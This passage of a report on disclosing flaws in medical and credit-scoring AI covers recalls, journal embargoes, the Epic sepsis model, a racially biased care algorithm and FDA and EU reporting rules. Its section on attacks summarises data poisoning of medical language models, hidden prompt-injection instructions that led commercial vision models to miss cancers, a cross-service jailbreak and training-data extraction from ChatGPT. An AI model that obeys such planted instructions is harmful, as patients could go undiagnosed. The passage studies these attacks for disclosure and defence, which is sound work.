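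IMVARIA updated Fibresolve to its second version under such a plan, which specified the kinds of change the company could make and how it had to test them. The new version had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The company also had to show that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. That margin is generous, since a 10-point fall in sensitivity would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients with the disease. The actual results made a fall in sensitivity of more than about one point unlikely.

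A change control plan is most useful for improvements the maker can foresee. The supplier of the X-ray classifier may have a plan that allows retraining on more images, which would probably cover adding marked scans. The plan may not cover a repair that requires a different kind of input or a narrower intended use. Most makers have no plan. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) included one. The share may have grown since the FDA completed its guidance that December.

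Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software-version updates, though a new version may not include new weights. Hospitals can also retrain a model themselves, but *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review of the clinical evidence, warns that local retraining may require new validation and change who is liable for errors. A hospital that fixes its own copy of a risk score could therefore take on responsibility that the supplier previously held.

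The rules for assistants built on language models are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

In the United States, a bank usually re-validates and approves a changed model internally. The developers document the change, a team that did not build the model tests it, and a committee or senior manager decides whether to use it. A new loan may take a year or more to go bad, so the team tests a changed credit-scoring model on old loans. Those loans leave out the applicants the bank refused, whom the old model may have scored wrongly.

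Fixing a credit-scoring model can also cause regressions. A bank can keep its approval rate at 60% while refusing some applicants it would have accepted under the old score. If it keeps the old cut-off, the approval rate may change as well, because 650 on the new score may not represent the same risk as 650 on the old one. The validators should check whether the applicants who get a different decision have something in common, such as having recently moved house.

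These checks are worth having, but the delay leaves patients and borrowers exposed to the flaw for longer. The supplier should therefore send its customers a warning and a temporary measure before it starts validating the new weights.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. If the lab has published the weights for download, it can release a corrected version and remove the old one from the model hub, but it cannot change or delete the copies that hospitals and software firms have already saved. Those copies work without contacting the lab. The model's licence might require users to stop using a flawed version, but the lab often does not know who the users are.

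The copies also change, which makes them harder to identify. Lohn and Hoffman point out that security teams usually find affected computers by software version, and check that an update is genuine by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A hospital could compare the fingerprint of its weights with that of the flawed release, but once the health-AI company has fine-tuned the model, the fingerprint is completely different, even if the model still gives the bad advice about blood thinners.

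To adopt a corrected base model, the health-AI company would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. The software firm would have to check that its standing instructions still work, and the hospital would have to approve the result. Any of them may decide the present version is good enough, or may have gone out of business. The lab could publish the difference between its old and new weights for others to add to their copies, but the correction may not work on weights that someone has since altered. Each company would still have to test the result.

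Open weights do let the hospital test its own copy without the lab's permission, keep using a version it trusts, and pay someone to repair the model if the lab will not. The lab can help by publishing the names of the affected releases and a set of test questions, so that anyone with a model derived from one of them can check whether it has the flaw. If the flaw is a dangerous jailbreak, however, the test questions would also show attackers how to carry it out.

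### Recalls of AI medical devices

One might expect the FDA's recall records to show how often model flaws force suppliers to act. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that makers usually start recalls voluntarily, and that a recall covers both removing and correcting a product that breaks the law. A software update can therefore count as a recall, even if the product does not go back to the factory.

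*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, and another 44 involved delayed or lost function. The study counted each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so a fault that affected several devices appears several times. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

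Recalls often came early and stayed open for a long time. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. When the study ended, 108 were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. The 90 days that people who find software flaws customarily allow for a fix look short by comparison.

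*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The paper's statistical model of the time to recall allows for newer devices having had less time to fail. The researchers also searched for problem reports in the FDA's MAUDE database and in safety notices from 18 European countries, but found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

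Both studies suggest that testing before sale matters, although the evidence from Ren and colleagues is weaker. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, against 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the clearest remaining signal was for devices missing information on such studies. Their estimated recall rate was 1.39 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

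Many faults outside a model can produce a wrong diagnosis, so the 109 diagnostic or measurement errors may not all be model flaws. Lin and colleagues give one example recall for each of the 40 recalled devices in their own sample, which had 113 recalls in total. In one case, badly made chemical probes caused false positives. In others, software flipped images or brought up the wrong patient's scan, and lubricating grease left spots on images of the head. Only one example, low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, looks much like a model flaw. Two more, incorrect measurements and wrong estimates from stray video frames, might involve a model, but the descriptions are too brief to tell.

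Chen and colleagues examined the official root causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. The largest category was software design, with 68 recalls, and makers were still investigating another 37. There is no category for training data or learned weights, so a model flaw would probably be listed under software design, alongside ordinary programming errors. Seven recalls came from software changes or poor control over them, which suggests that an update can sometimes cause another recall.

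Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 14 of 664 software-only products (2.1%), but 29 of 239 that combined software with hardware (12.1%). If flawed models caused most recalls, the gap would probably be smaller. But suppliers may also fix software-only products through routine updates that nobody labels as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those. The records therefore cannot show how common model flaws are, only that hardly any recall can be traced to one. A hospital that waits for a recall notice may never learn that its classifier misclassifies a certain kind of patient.

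### Telling users when no patch is coming

Lohn and Hoffman argued in 2022 that disclosure had to change because many model flaws would never get a proper patch. A repair costs money and reduces accuracy, and it may make a different attack easier. In their example, a defence against images that hide a tank could make it easier to create images in which a tank seems to appear. A supplier may reasonably decide to leave such a flaw unfixed, and its customers then run a product with a known weakness.

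Lohn and Hoffman compare this to old software that its maker no longer supports. In 2017, the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service hard, partly because the NHS relied on old Windows XP systems that had no patch for a known flaw. The British government has a policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no security benefit in fixing one flaw in such a product. Lohn and Hoffman point out that the same reasoning could leave the users of many models unaware of their risks. They want disclosures to focus on protective measures and to go to users and their security staff as well as vendors.

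In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto want organisations to apply existing software security policies to AI, partly because too many adopters are oblivious to its weaknesses. They also want AI governance rules to cover cybersecurity. This is compatible with Lohn and Hoffman's position, but a hospital that simply adds models to its patching routine will still have no patch for many of the models' flaws.

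Later cases support the advice to tell users, but not all of the reasoning behind it. Lohn and Hoffman thought it fairly safe to publish working examples of attacks, which users would need in order to test their own systems, because they expected attacks to be unreliable outside the laboratory. Attacks that use altered images may still be unreliable there, but jailbreaks like those in VU#667211 worked across many services. Lohn and Hoffman also expected flaws to be specific to one user's model, because suppliers tailor models to their customers. This is true of recalibrated risk scores, but many assistants now share a base model and can inherit its flaws. A finder with a working jailbreak should therefore give it privately to the companies and hospitals that can test for it.

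Lohn and Hoffman accept that users may need larger security teams if they take over work from vendors. A large hospital network could hire people to compare thresholds and test filters. A small clinic can do little more than switch the assistant off or have a nurse read every message, and the Kenyan results suggest that human checks can miss many errors. Even when a supplier cannot repair the weights, it is better placed than the clinic to find out which threshold or filter reduces the harm and what side effects it has. The supplier should send those results with the warning.

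## Publishing flaws in scientific journals

Hospital researchers can test a risk score on patient records that outsiders cannot see, and they tend to report any flaw they find in a paper. The public then learns of the flaw on a scientific journal's timetable, which was not designed for reporting product faults. Machine learning also has no settled custom for what should happen before the paper appears. Cattell and colleagues call the disclosure of ethical problems in the field ad hoc and reactive, and note that it has relied mainly on social media complaints, press coverage, lawsuits and public pressure.

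### Two kinds of embargo

A security embargo gives the vendor time to work on a fix, but a journal's embargo applies to the press. The journal sends reporters an accepted paper a few days early, on condition that they publish nothing before a set hour. Reporters get time to read the paper and interview people, and the journal gets coverage on the day of publication. A vendor may first hear of the flaw when a reporter calls for comment, leaving it enough time to write a statement but not to repair the model.

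A finder can adjust the length of a security embargo, but a press embargo ends when the journal publishes, whether or not there is a fix.

The rules behind the two embargoes can also conflict. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, warns that sharing the contents of an accepted but unpublished paper with a manufacturer or government agency violates many journals' policies. It makes an exception for public health hazards, such as serious adverse effects of medical devices, and asks authors to agree on the disclosure with the editor first if possible. A dangerous risk score would probably qualify, but an author may not want to risk a newly accepted paper by relying on the exception, so it is simpler to tell the vendor before the journal accepts the paper.

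The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has advised authors that telling vendors 45 to 90 days before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations. A researcher who finds a flaw in a medical model may get quite different advice from a security conference than from a scientific journal.

### How long publication takes

Peer review, in which other scientists assess a paper before the journal accepts it, can alone take longer than the customary 90 days. *Science* received Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) on 8 March 2019, accepted it on 4 October and published it on 25 October, 231 days after submission. The tests reported in Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues' *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) ended on 4 September 2024, and the paper appeared 150 days later.

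Preprints can reveal a flaw before any vendor has heard of it, because authors can post them online without peer review on the day they finish writing. Yang, Jin and colleagues posted *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* in 2024, and the journal version, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, followed in October 2025. Clusmann and colleagues had cited the preprint in February 2025. A vendor that waits for the journal version of an attack paper may therefore learn of the flaw many months after people who read preprints.

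Delaying publication gives authors time to check their results, but another team may publish first, and the authors can lose their evidence. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a vendor-hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and cannot reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it, so a reviewer who repeats the test four months later may find nothing wrong.

Delaying publication gives the vendor time to repair the model or prepare a reply, and the vendor can keep selling the product during the delay. It also gives reviewers more time to catch mistakes, but the paper may attract less attention if the news gets out first. Patients benefit mainly when the delay keeps a working attack from people who would use it.

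### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In the US, 56% of hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

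The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they chose, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

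Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for predicting sepsis that staff have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

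Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, without the tuning a hospital would do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher one would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases. More importantly, the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so this reply does not explain the 0.63. Hospitals also could not have tuned the model's coefficients, which were fixed in the first version, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The dispute over definitions is more serious because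 it affects every figure in the study.

The result also came from a single health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Researchers who compared more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals linked the variation to differences between the hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The single-system result was therefore a good reason for other hospitals to test the model on their own patients, but they could not infer from it how well the model would perform.

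The study covered patients hospitalized between December 2018 and October 2019, and the paper appeared 20 months later, in June 2021. In the meantime, hundreds of hospitals used the model, most of them presumably relying on Epic's figures. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's announcement mentions telling Epic before publication.

Epic later replaced the model, but publication may not have been the cause. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began developing the new version in February 2021, four months before the paper appeared, and released it in August 2022. Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, which Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, two years before Epic released that model, so the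 company had some time to reconsider its definition before the release.

The second version is better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, including Michigan's. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing the scores to clinicians.

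| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same patients and the same definition. Even in those rows, at least 74% of the patients the second version flagged did not have sepsis. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count, and the model is unreliable without one.

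Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. In May 2025, nearly four years after the paper, Epic reported that 125 health care organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. By August, 95 were using the second and more than 100 still had the first. The work involved may be part of the reason. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 past encounters, which a small hospital could not do with its own records.

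### A bias that the manufacturer confirmed

Obermeyer and colleagues involved the vendor only after finishing their analysis. They studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At a large academic hospital, they compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health. Among patients who scored just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

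The disparity arose because the algorithm used spending as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers suggested keeping the rest of the model but training it to predict a combined index of health and cost. In a test, this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

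According to their statement of competing interests, none of them had contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete. They took no money from the manufacturer and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. The manufacturer therefore had no influence over the finding, but had time to check it and help test a repair. The paper does not date the first contact, so it is unclear how much notice the manufacturer had.

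Hospitals did not yet have the repair when the paper came out. The researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a better predictor, which they hoped to include in a future version. The paper did not name the manufacturer, so hospitals could not tell from it whether they used the same product. The omission matters less because predicting cost was common in the industry. A hospital could ask any vendor what its score predicted, and the paper explained why the answer mattered. A private report to one company would not have warned other companies' customers.

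Telling doctors about the bias would probably have helped only a little. They could already see information from patients' records when deciding whom to enrol, yet 19.2% of the patients who entered the program were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if patients had been enrolled at random within each level of risk. A simulation that instead chose the patients with the worst predicted health at each level raised the share to 26.9%. To get close to that, doctors would have needed a measure of health alongside the risk score, as well as a warning about the bias.

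### Naming companies and testing them again

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) borrowed more directly from software security. They followed up *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that found three commercial face-analysis systems were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. They treated the audit as a coordinated disclosure, with the companies notified first and then named in the published results. They then retested the products to measure what had changed. According to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, Raji and Buolamwini judged the companies by whether they had significantly reduced the gaps in error between groups defined by both sex and skin type.

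Most disclosures lack a second test. When a vendor announces a fix, as the makers of the Cylance antivirus program did, outsiders may have no measurement to check the claim against. If the auditor keeps the test and repeats it after six months, the public can see whether the product has improved.

The improvement may be narrow, however. *Saving Face* (2020) compared error rates for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women when systems classified people's gender. The gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Auditors had publicly criticised both companies on this task, and both had since updated their products. For Clarifai, the gap was 19.10 points. But the paper also found large disparities on other tasks, and suggests that audits may only give companies a reason to fix what the auditor published. (Clarifai is also a much smaller company than the other two, so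 public criticism may not explain the whole difference.)

If a paper reports that a risk score is too low for patients over eighty, the vendor may correct the score for those patients and never check it for patients with kidney disease. Publishing the method used to find the flaw makes this less likely, because others can then apply it to groups the paper did not study. Obermeyer and colleagues could not share patient records, but they released their code and a synthetic data set.

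### Attacks on medical AI

Papers about attacks raise a different problem, because describing a flaw may help someone exploit it. Finlayson and colleagues (2019) warned in *Science* that some people could profit, for example through insurance fraud, by altering medical images so that diagnostic classifiers would misclassify them. They demonstrated such attacks on classifiers built for research, so there was no vendor to notify.

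Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated adding false medical information to a popular data set for language models, and found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* also presents a defence, which checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The team said it wanted to raise awareness of the risk. Its leader, Eric Oermann, told NYU Langone that language models rely heavily on unverified training data. Because the study simulated an attack rather than finding a fault in a particular product, early notice would probably have been most useful to those who maintain the data set or train models on it.

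Clusmann and colleagues asked four commercial models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. In some tests they attacked the model by adding instructions to the text or image that told it to report nothing wrong. Some of the instructions were so small or faint that a person would probably miss them.

| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with the attack |
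|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The results in the first column, where nobody interfered with the models, should worry a clinician as much as those in the second. The researchers had chosen lesions that looked highly suspicious, and the models still missed between a sixth and two-fifths of them. Anyone could publish that warning immediately, since it contains nothing an attacker could use.

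The article does not mention notifying Anthropic, OpenAI or Reka AI. Its ethics statement defends public disclosure as a way to encourage defences and make the risks of language models more transparent. Clusmann and colleagues had some reason to think secrecy would achieve little. Other researchers had already described the general type of attack, and the team expected it to be hard to fix because the model is simply following instructions. They tried reminding the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, but neither measure helped three of the four models.

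The reminder did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reducing the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. If one sentence could make that much difference, the model's developer might have found a better defence with the test images and a few months' notice. The researchers could have given that notice without delaying publication, which came five months after their last test. Research on hidden instructions has continued, including in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (July 2026), which Clusmann wrote with Zhang, Qadir and colleagues.

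Researchers can notify a vendor before publishing a flaw, even when the vendor is a competitor. Cattell and colleagues describe a 2023 paper from Google on an attack that made OpenAI's ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI privately and waited the standard 90 days before publishing.

### Publishing at once, or telling the vendor first

The case for publishing at once is that clinicians need the warning and can act on it without the vendor. A hospital that had known about the Michigan result in early 2020 could have tested Epic's model on its own patients that spring, even if Epic did not agree that anything was wrong.

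One objection is that a preprint has not been peer reviewed and may be wrong, so a hospital might switch off a useful model because of it. This is a real risk, but a hospital with enough past cases can check the claim first. It would need to do so even after peer review, given how much the results for Epic's model varied. A small hospital that cannot check would do better to ask a larger hospital or its vendor for figures than to act on a single preprint.

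Researchers also worry that a vendor will use the notice to stall, threaten legal action or quietly change the product so that nobody can repeat the test. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their good experience may not be typical. But researchers can finish the analysis and save dated copies of the model's outputs before giving notice, then tell the vendor when they intend to publish rather than ask permission. If the vendor then fixes the model without announcing it, patients still benefit and the researchers still have their evidence.

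The usual argument for notifying a vendor before publication is that the vendor needs time to prepare a fix. Cattell and colleagues write that a vendor whose model is found to be biased deserves a chance to correct it. For hospitals, a better reason may be that the vendor can improve the study. The manufacturer that Obermeyer and colleagues contacted had data on about 75 times as many patients as they did, and its confirmation made the finding much harder to dismiss.

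Epic and the Michigan researchers argued about definitions of sepsis in public, after hospitals had read the headlines. If they had talked earlier, the paper might have shown more clearly how much of the gap came from the definition. Dutta and colleagues showed how much the definition mattered for the second version, whose AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis in the same patients.

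This exchange takes a few weeks and does not justify keeping the flaw from hospitals until the vendor has a fix. If a score misses sick patients, the authors could give the vendor two or three weeks to point out errors, then post a preprint and submit the paper. If the flaw allows an attack, they could notify the affected companies on the day they submit and leave the working details out of any preprint. Peer review would usually give the companies more than 90 days without delaying the paper. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could notify companies whose models the authors had not tested.

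Editors could encourage authors to tell vendors about flaws before publication, and it would take little effort. Many journals already require statements on funding, ethics and competing interests, and they could add one on disclosure that lists which vendors the authors told, when they told them, and which version of the product they tested. Authors who told nobody would have to explain why, and reviewers could ask about it while there was still time to notify the vendor.

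## Legal duties to report to medical and financial authorities

Banks and medical device makers have legal duties to report some problems to the authorities that supervise them. Coordinated disclosure starts when someone finds a flaw and normally ends in publication, whereas a legal report usually follows harm, or a failure that could easily have caused it, and the authority may keep the report confidential. A vendor can therefore meet every legal deadline without other hospitals or borrowers hearing of the flaw.

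### Connected medical devices in the United States

The US medical law closest to CVD is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. To get FDA authorisation for such a device, its maker must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale. The trade magazine 24x7 explains that the plan must include procedures for coordinated disclosure, and that the maker must also list the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The FDA (2026) issued final guidance on these legally binding requirements in February. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out that the guidance's recommendations are non-binding.

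If the X-ray classifier is such a device, someone who finds a flaw in it should at least be able to reach its maker. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no channel for reports. The component list could also help a hospital trace a flaw to a base model, although a maker could reasonably decide that trained weights don't count as a software component.

The FDA's time limits come from an older document, FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which dates from 2016. The agency distinguishes vulnerabilities by whether existing safeguards keep the risk to patients acceptable. If they do, the maker can fix the vulnerability in a routine update. If they do not, the risk is "uncontrolled", and the maker normally has to report its correction under a regulation called Part 806, within 10 working days of starting it. However, the FDA does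 not intend to enforce this requirement if the maker meets four conditions, which National Law Review lists:

- Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event associated with the vulnerability.
- The maker tells its customers and users about the vulnerability within 30 days of learning of it.
- The maker fixes the vulnerability within 60 days.
- The maker is an active member of an organisation through which companies share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

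According to another National Law Review article, a fix has to include validating the change and distributing it to customers, so that the remaining risk is acceptable. A maker that misses a deadline has to file the report it would otherwise have avoided. The 30-day and 60-day deadlines are therefore conditions for not having to report, and they do not limit how long a flaw may exist.

The 30-day condition suits model flaws better than most embargoes do, because hospitals hear about the problem before there is a fix. Within those 30 days, the maker of the X-ray classifier could advise radiologists to reread every image that the classifier labels healthy. The 60-day condition is harder to meet, because retraining and testing the classifier could take longer, especially if its change control plan does not cover the repair. The maker could argue that rereading makes the remaining risk acceptable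 in the meantime, but this depends on radiologists having time for it.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance does not cover purely statistical flaws, because it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat could exploit. Nobody exploits a risk score that is too low for patients over eighty, so its maker has no 30-day deadline for warning hospitals, even if errors in the score injure more patients than the marked X-rays do.

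### When a wrong output becomes a malfunction

A separate regulation, Part 803, applies whether or not an attacker was involved. A device maker must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days. Reporting malfunctions is optional for hospitals.

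The information can come from any source, so a finder who tells the maker about an injured patient may start the 30-day period. The FDA publishes edited versions of these reports in its MAUDE database.

A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's performance specifications, which include every claim on the label, or to otherwise perform as intended. One missed pneumonia does not contradict a claim of 80% sensitivity, so the maker may conclude that the device did not malfunction. The maker would still have to report the case if the miss may have contributed to a serious injury, but someone first has to suspect that it did. When a patient deteriorates after a low risk score, doctors may attribute this to the existing illness and never ask whether a correct score would have brought help sooner.

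Part 806 applies when the maker acts. A maker that recalibrates its score to protect older patients generally has to report the correction, because it reduces a risk to health, but one that never checks how the score performs for those patients may have nothing to report. The rule is sensible for a faulty pump, because someone usually notices the fault, but it gives makers little reason to look for statistical flaws.

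### Which errors count in the prostate MRI case

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to keep collecting data on a device's safety and performance after sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into a higher risk class the more serious the harm it could cause (Niemiec, 2022, *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*). *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses what these rules would mean for a hypothetical deployment of a system that reads prostate MRI scans. It is a legal analysis, so it contains no data on how often errors occur.

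The system looks for clinically significant prostate cancer. If it rules this out with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. Every other case goes to a radiologist. The table applies Shojaei and colleagues' reading of the rules to several kinds of error.

| What happens | What the hospital or maker should do |
|---|---|
| The system clears a patient who has significant cancer | The hospital treats it as an incident and tells the maker, which must report it to the authority if it is serious |
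| Several cleared patients turn out to have cancer | The hospital reports the cluster as a suspected serious incident |
| Performance drops at one hospital or for one ethnic group | The drop triggers a report |
| Obvious advanced cancers get low-confidence results more often | The maker assesses the pattern for a trend report |
| The system finds the cancer but increasingly highlights the wrong place on the scan | The maker assesses the pattern for a trend report |

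The maker has two days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. It can send an incomplete report and update it later, and it should report even if it is unsure whether it has to.

Within this system, trend reports suit model flaws best because they can be based on a pattern of minor errors. Suppose the maker of a risk score promises that it flags 80% of patients who go on to deteriorate. In three months, 50 patients over eighty deteriorate at one hospital, and the score misses 18 of them instead of the expected 10. Nurses notice all 18 in time, so there is no serious incident. At the promised rate, the number missed would have a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8, so 18 is nearly three standard deviations too many. This is a good reason for the maker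 to investigate and, if the increase could change the balance of benefits and risks, to report it.

The maker can do this only if the hospital records the misses and passes them on. A miss by the prostate system may go unnoticed for years because no radiologist reads the scans it clears. Shojaei and colleagues suggest that radiologists check a random sample of the cleared cases, but a small sample would not reveal much. If the system clears 1,000 patients a year and 10 of them have cancer, radiologists who check 50 of the scans have only about a 40% chance of seeing even one of the missed cancers.

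*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which only 29% of radiologists using AI devices considered themselves familiar with the regulation and its monitoring requirements. The society's expert panel recommends that hospitals collect performance data through a partly automated system instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it. The panel also wants every hospital that uses a device to be able to request combined data on the device's performance. Hospitals could then compare their own results with those of others, which would partly make up for the confidentiality of incident reports.

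After a maker takes corrective action, it must send users a safety notice that identifies the affected versions, the risk and what users should do. Authorities make these notices public. In one of Shojaei and colleagues' examples, the system misses more cancers with a particular scanner setting, and hospitals respond to the notice by sending scans made with that setting to a radiologist until an update arrives. The notice would be as useful as any CVE record, but hospitals receive it only after the maker has accepted that there is a problem and decided what to do.

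Drug safety monitoring relies less on the manufacturer. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that patients, carers and clinicians can all report suspected side effects, and that the reports go into public databases. They want a similar system for medical AI, with reports that describe the software version, the data processing and the events leading up to the error. Doctors can sometimes test whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping it and starting it again. For a model, investigators would try to reproduce the error and then remove or replace parts of the system to find the cause.

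### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure.

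Article 73's general duty covers physical harm, but providers of AI medical devices already report that under the device rules, so the article requires additional reports from them only for breaches of fundamental rights. The maker of the prostate system would report missed cancers under the device rules alone. If the system performed worse for one ethnic group and the difference amounted to unlawful discrimination, the maker might also have to report under the AI Act.

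Hospitals and banks cannot yet rely on Article 73 of the EU AI Act, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the EU postponed the rules for those in July 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the obligations for high-risk systems. The postponement is already in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. Stand-alone systems include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

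Even without the delay, providers in many countries might not have known where to send a report. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the act, according to Forkast. Systems on the market before the new dates also generally stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A maker might therefore hesitate to redesign a flawed model, because the repair could bring the product under those rules.

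### Clinical software that is not a medical device

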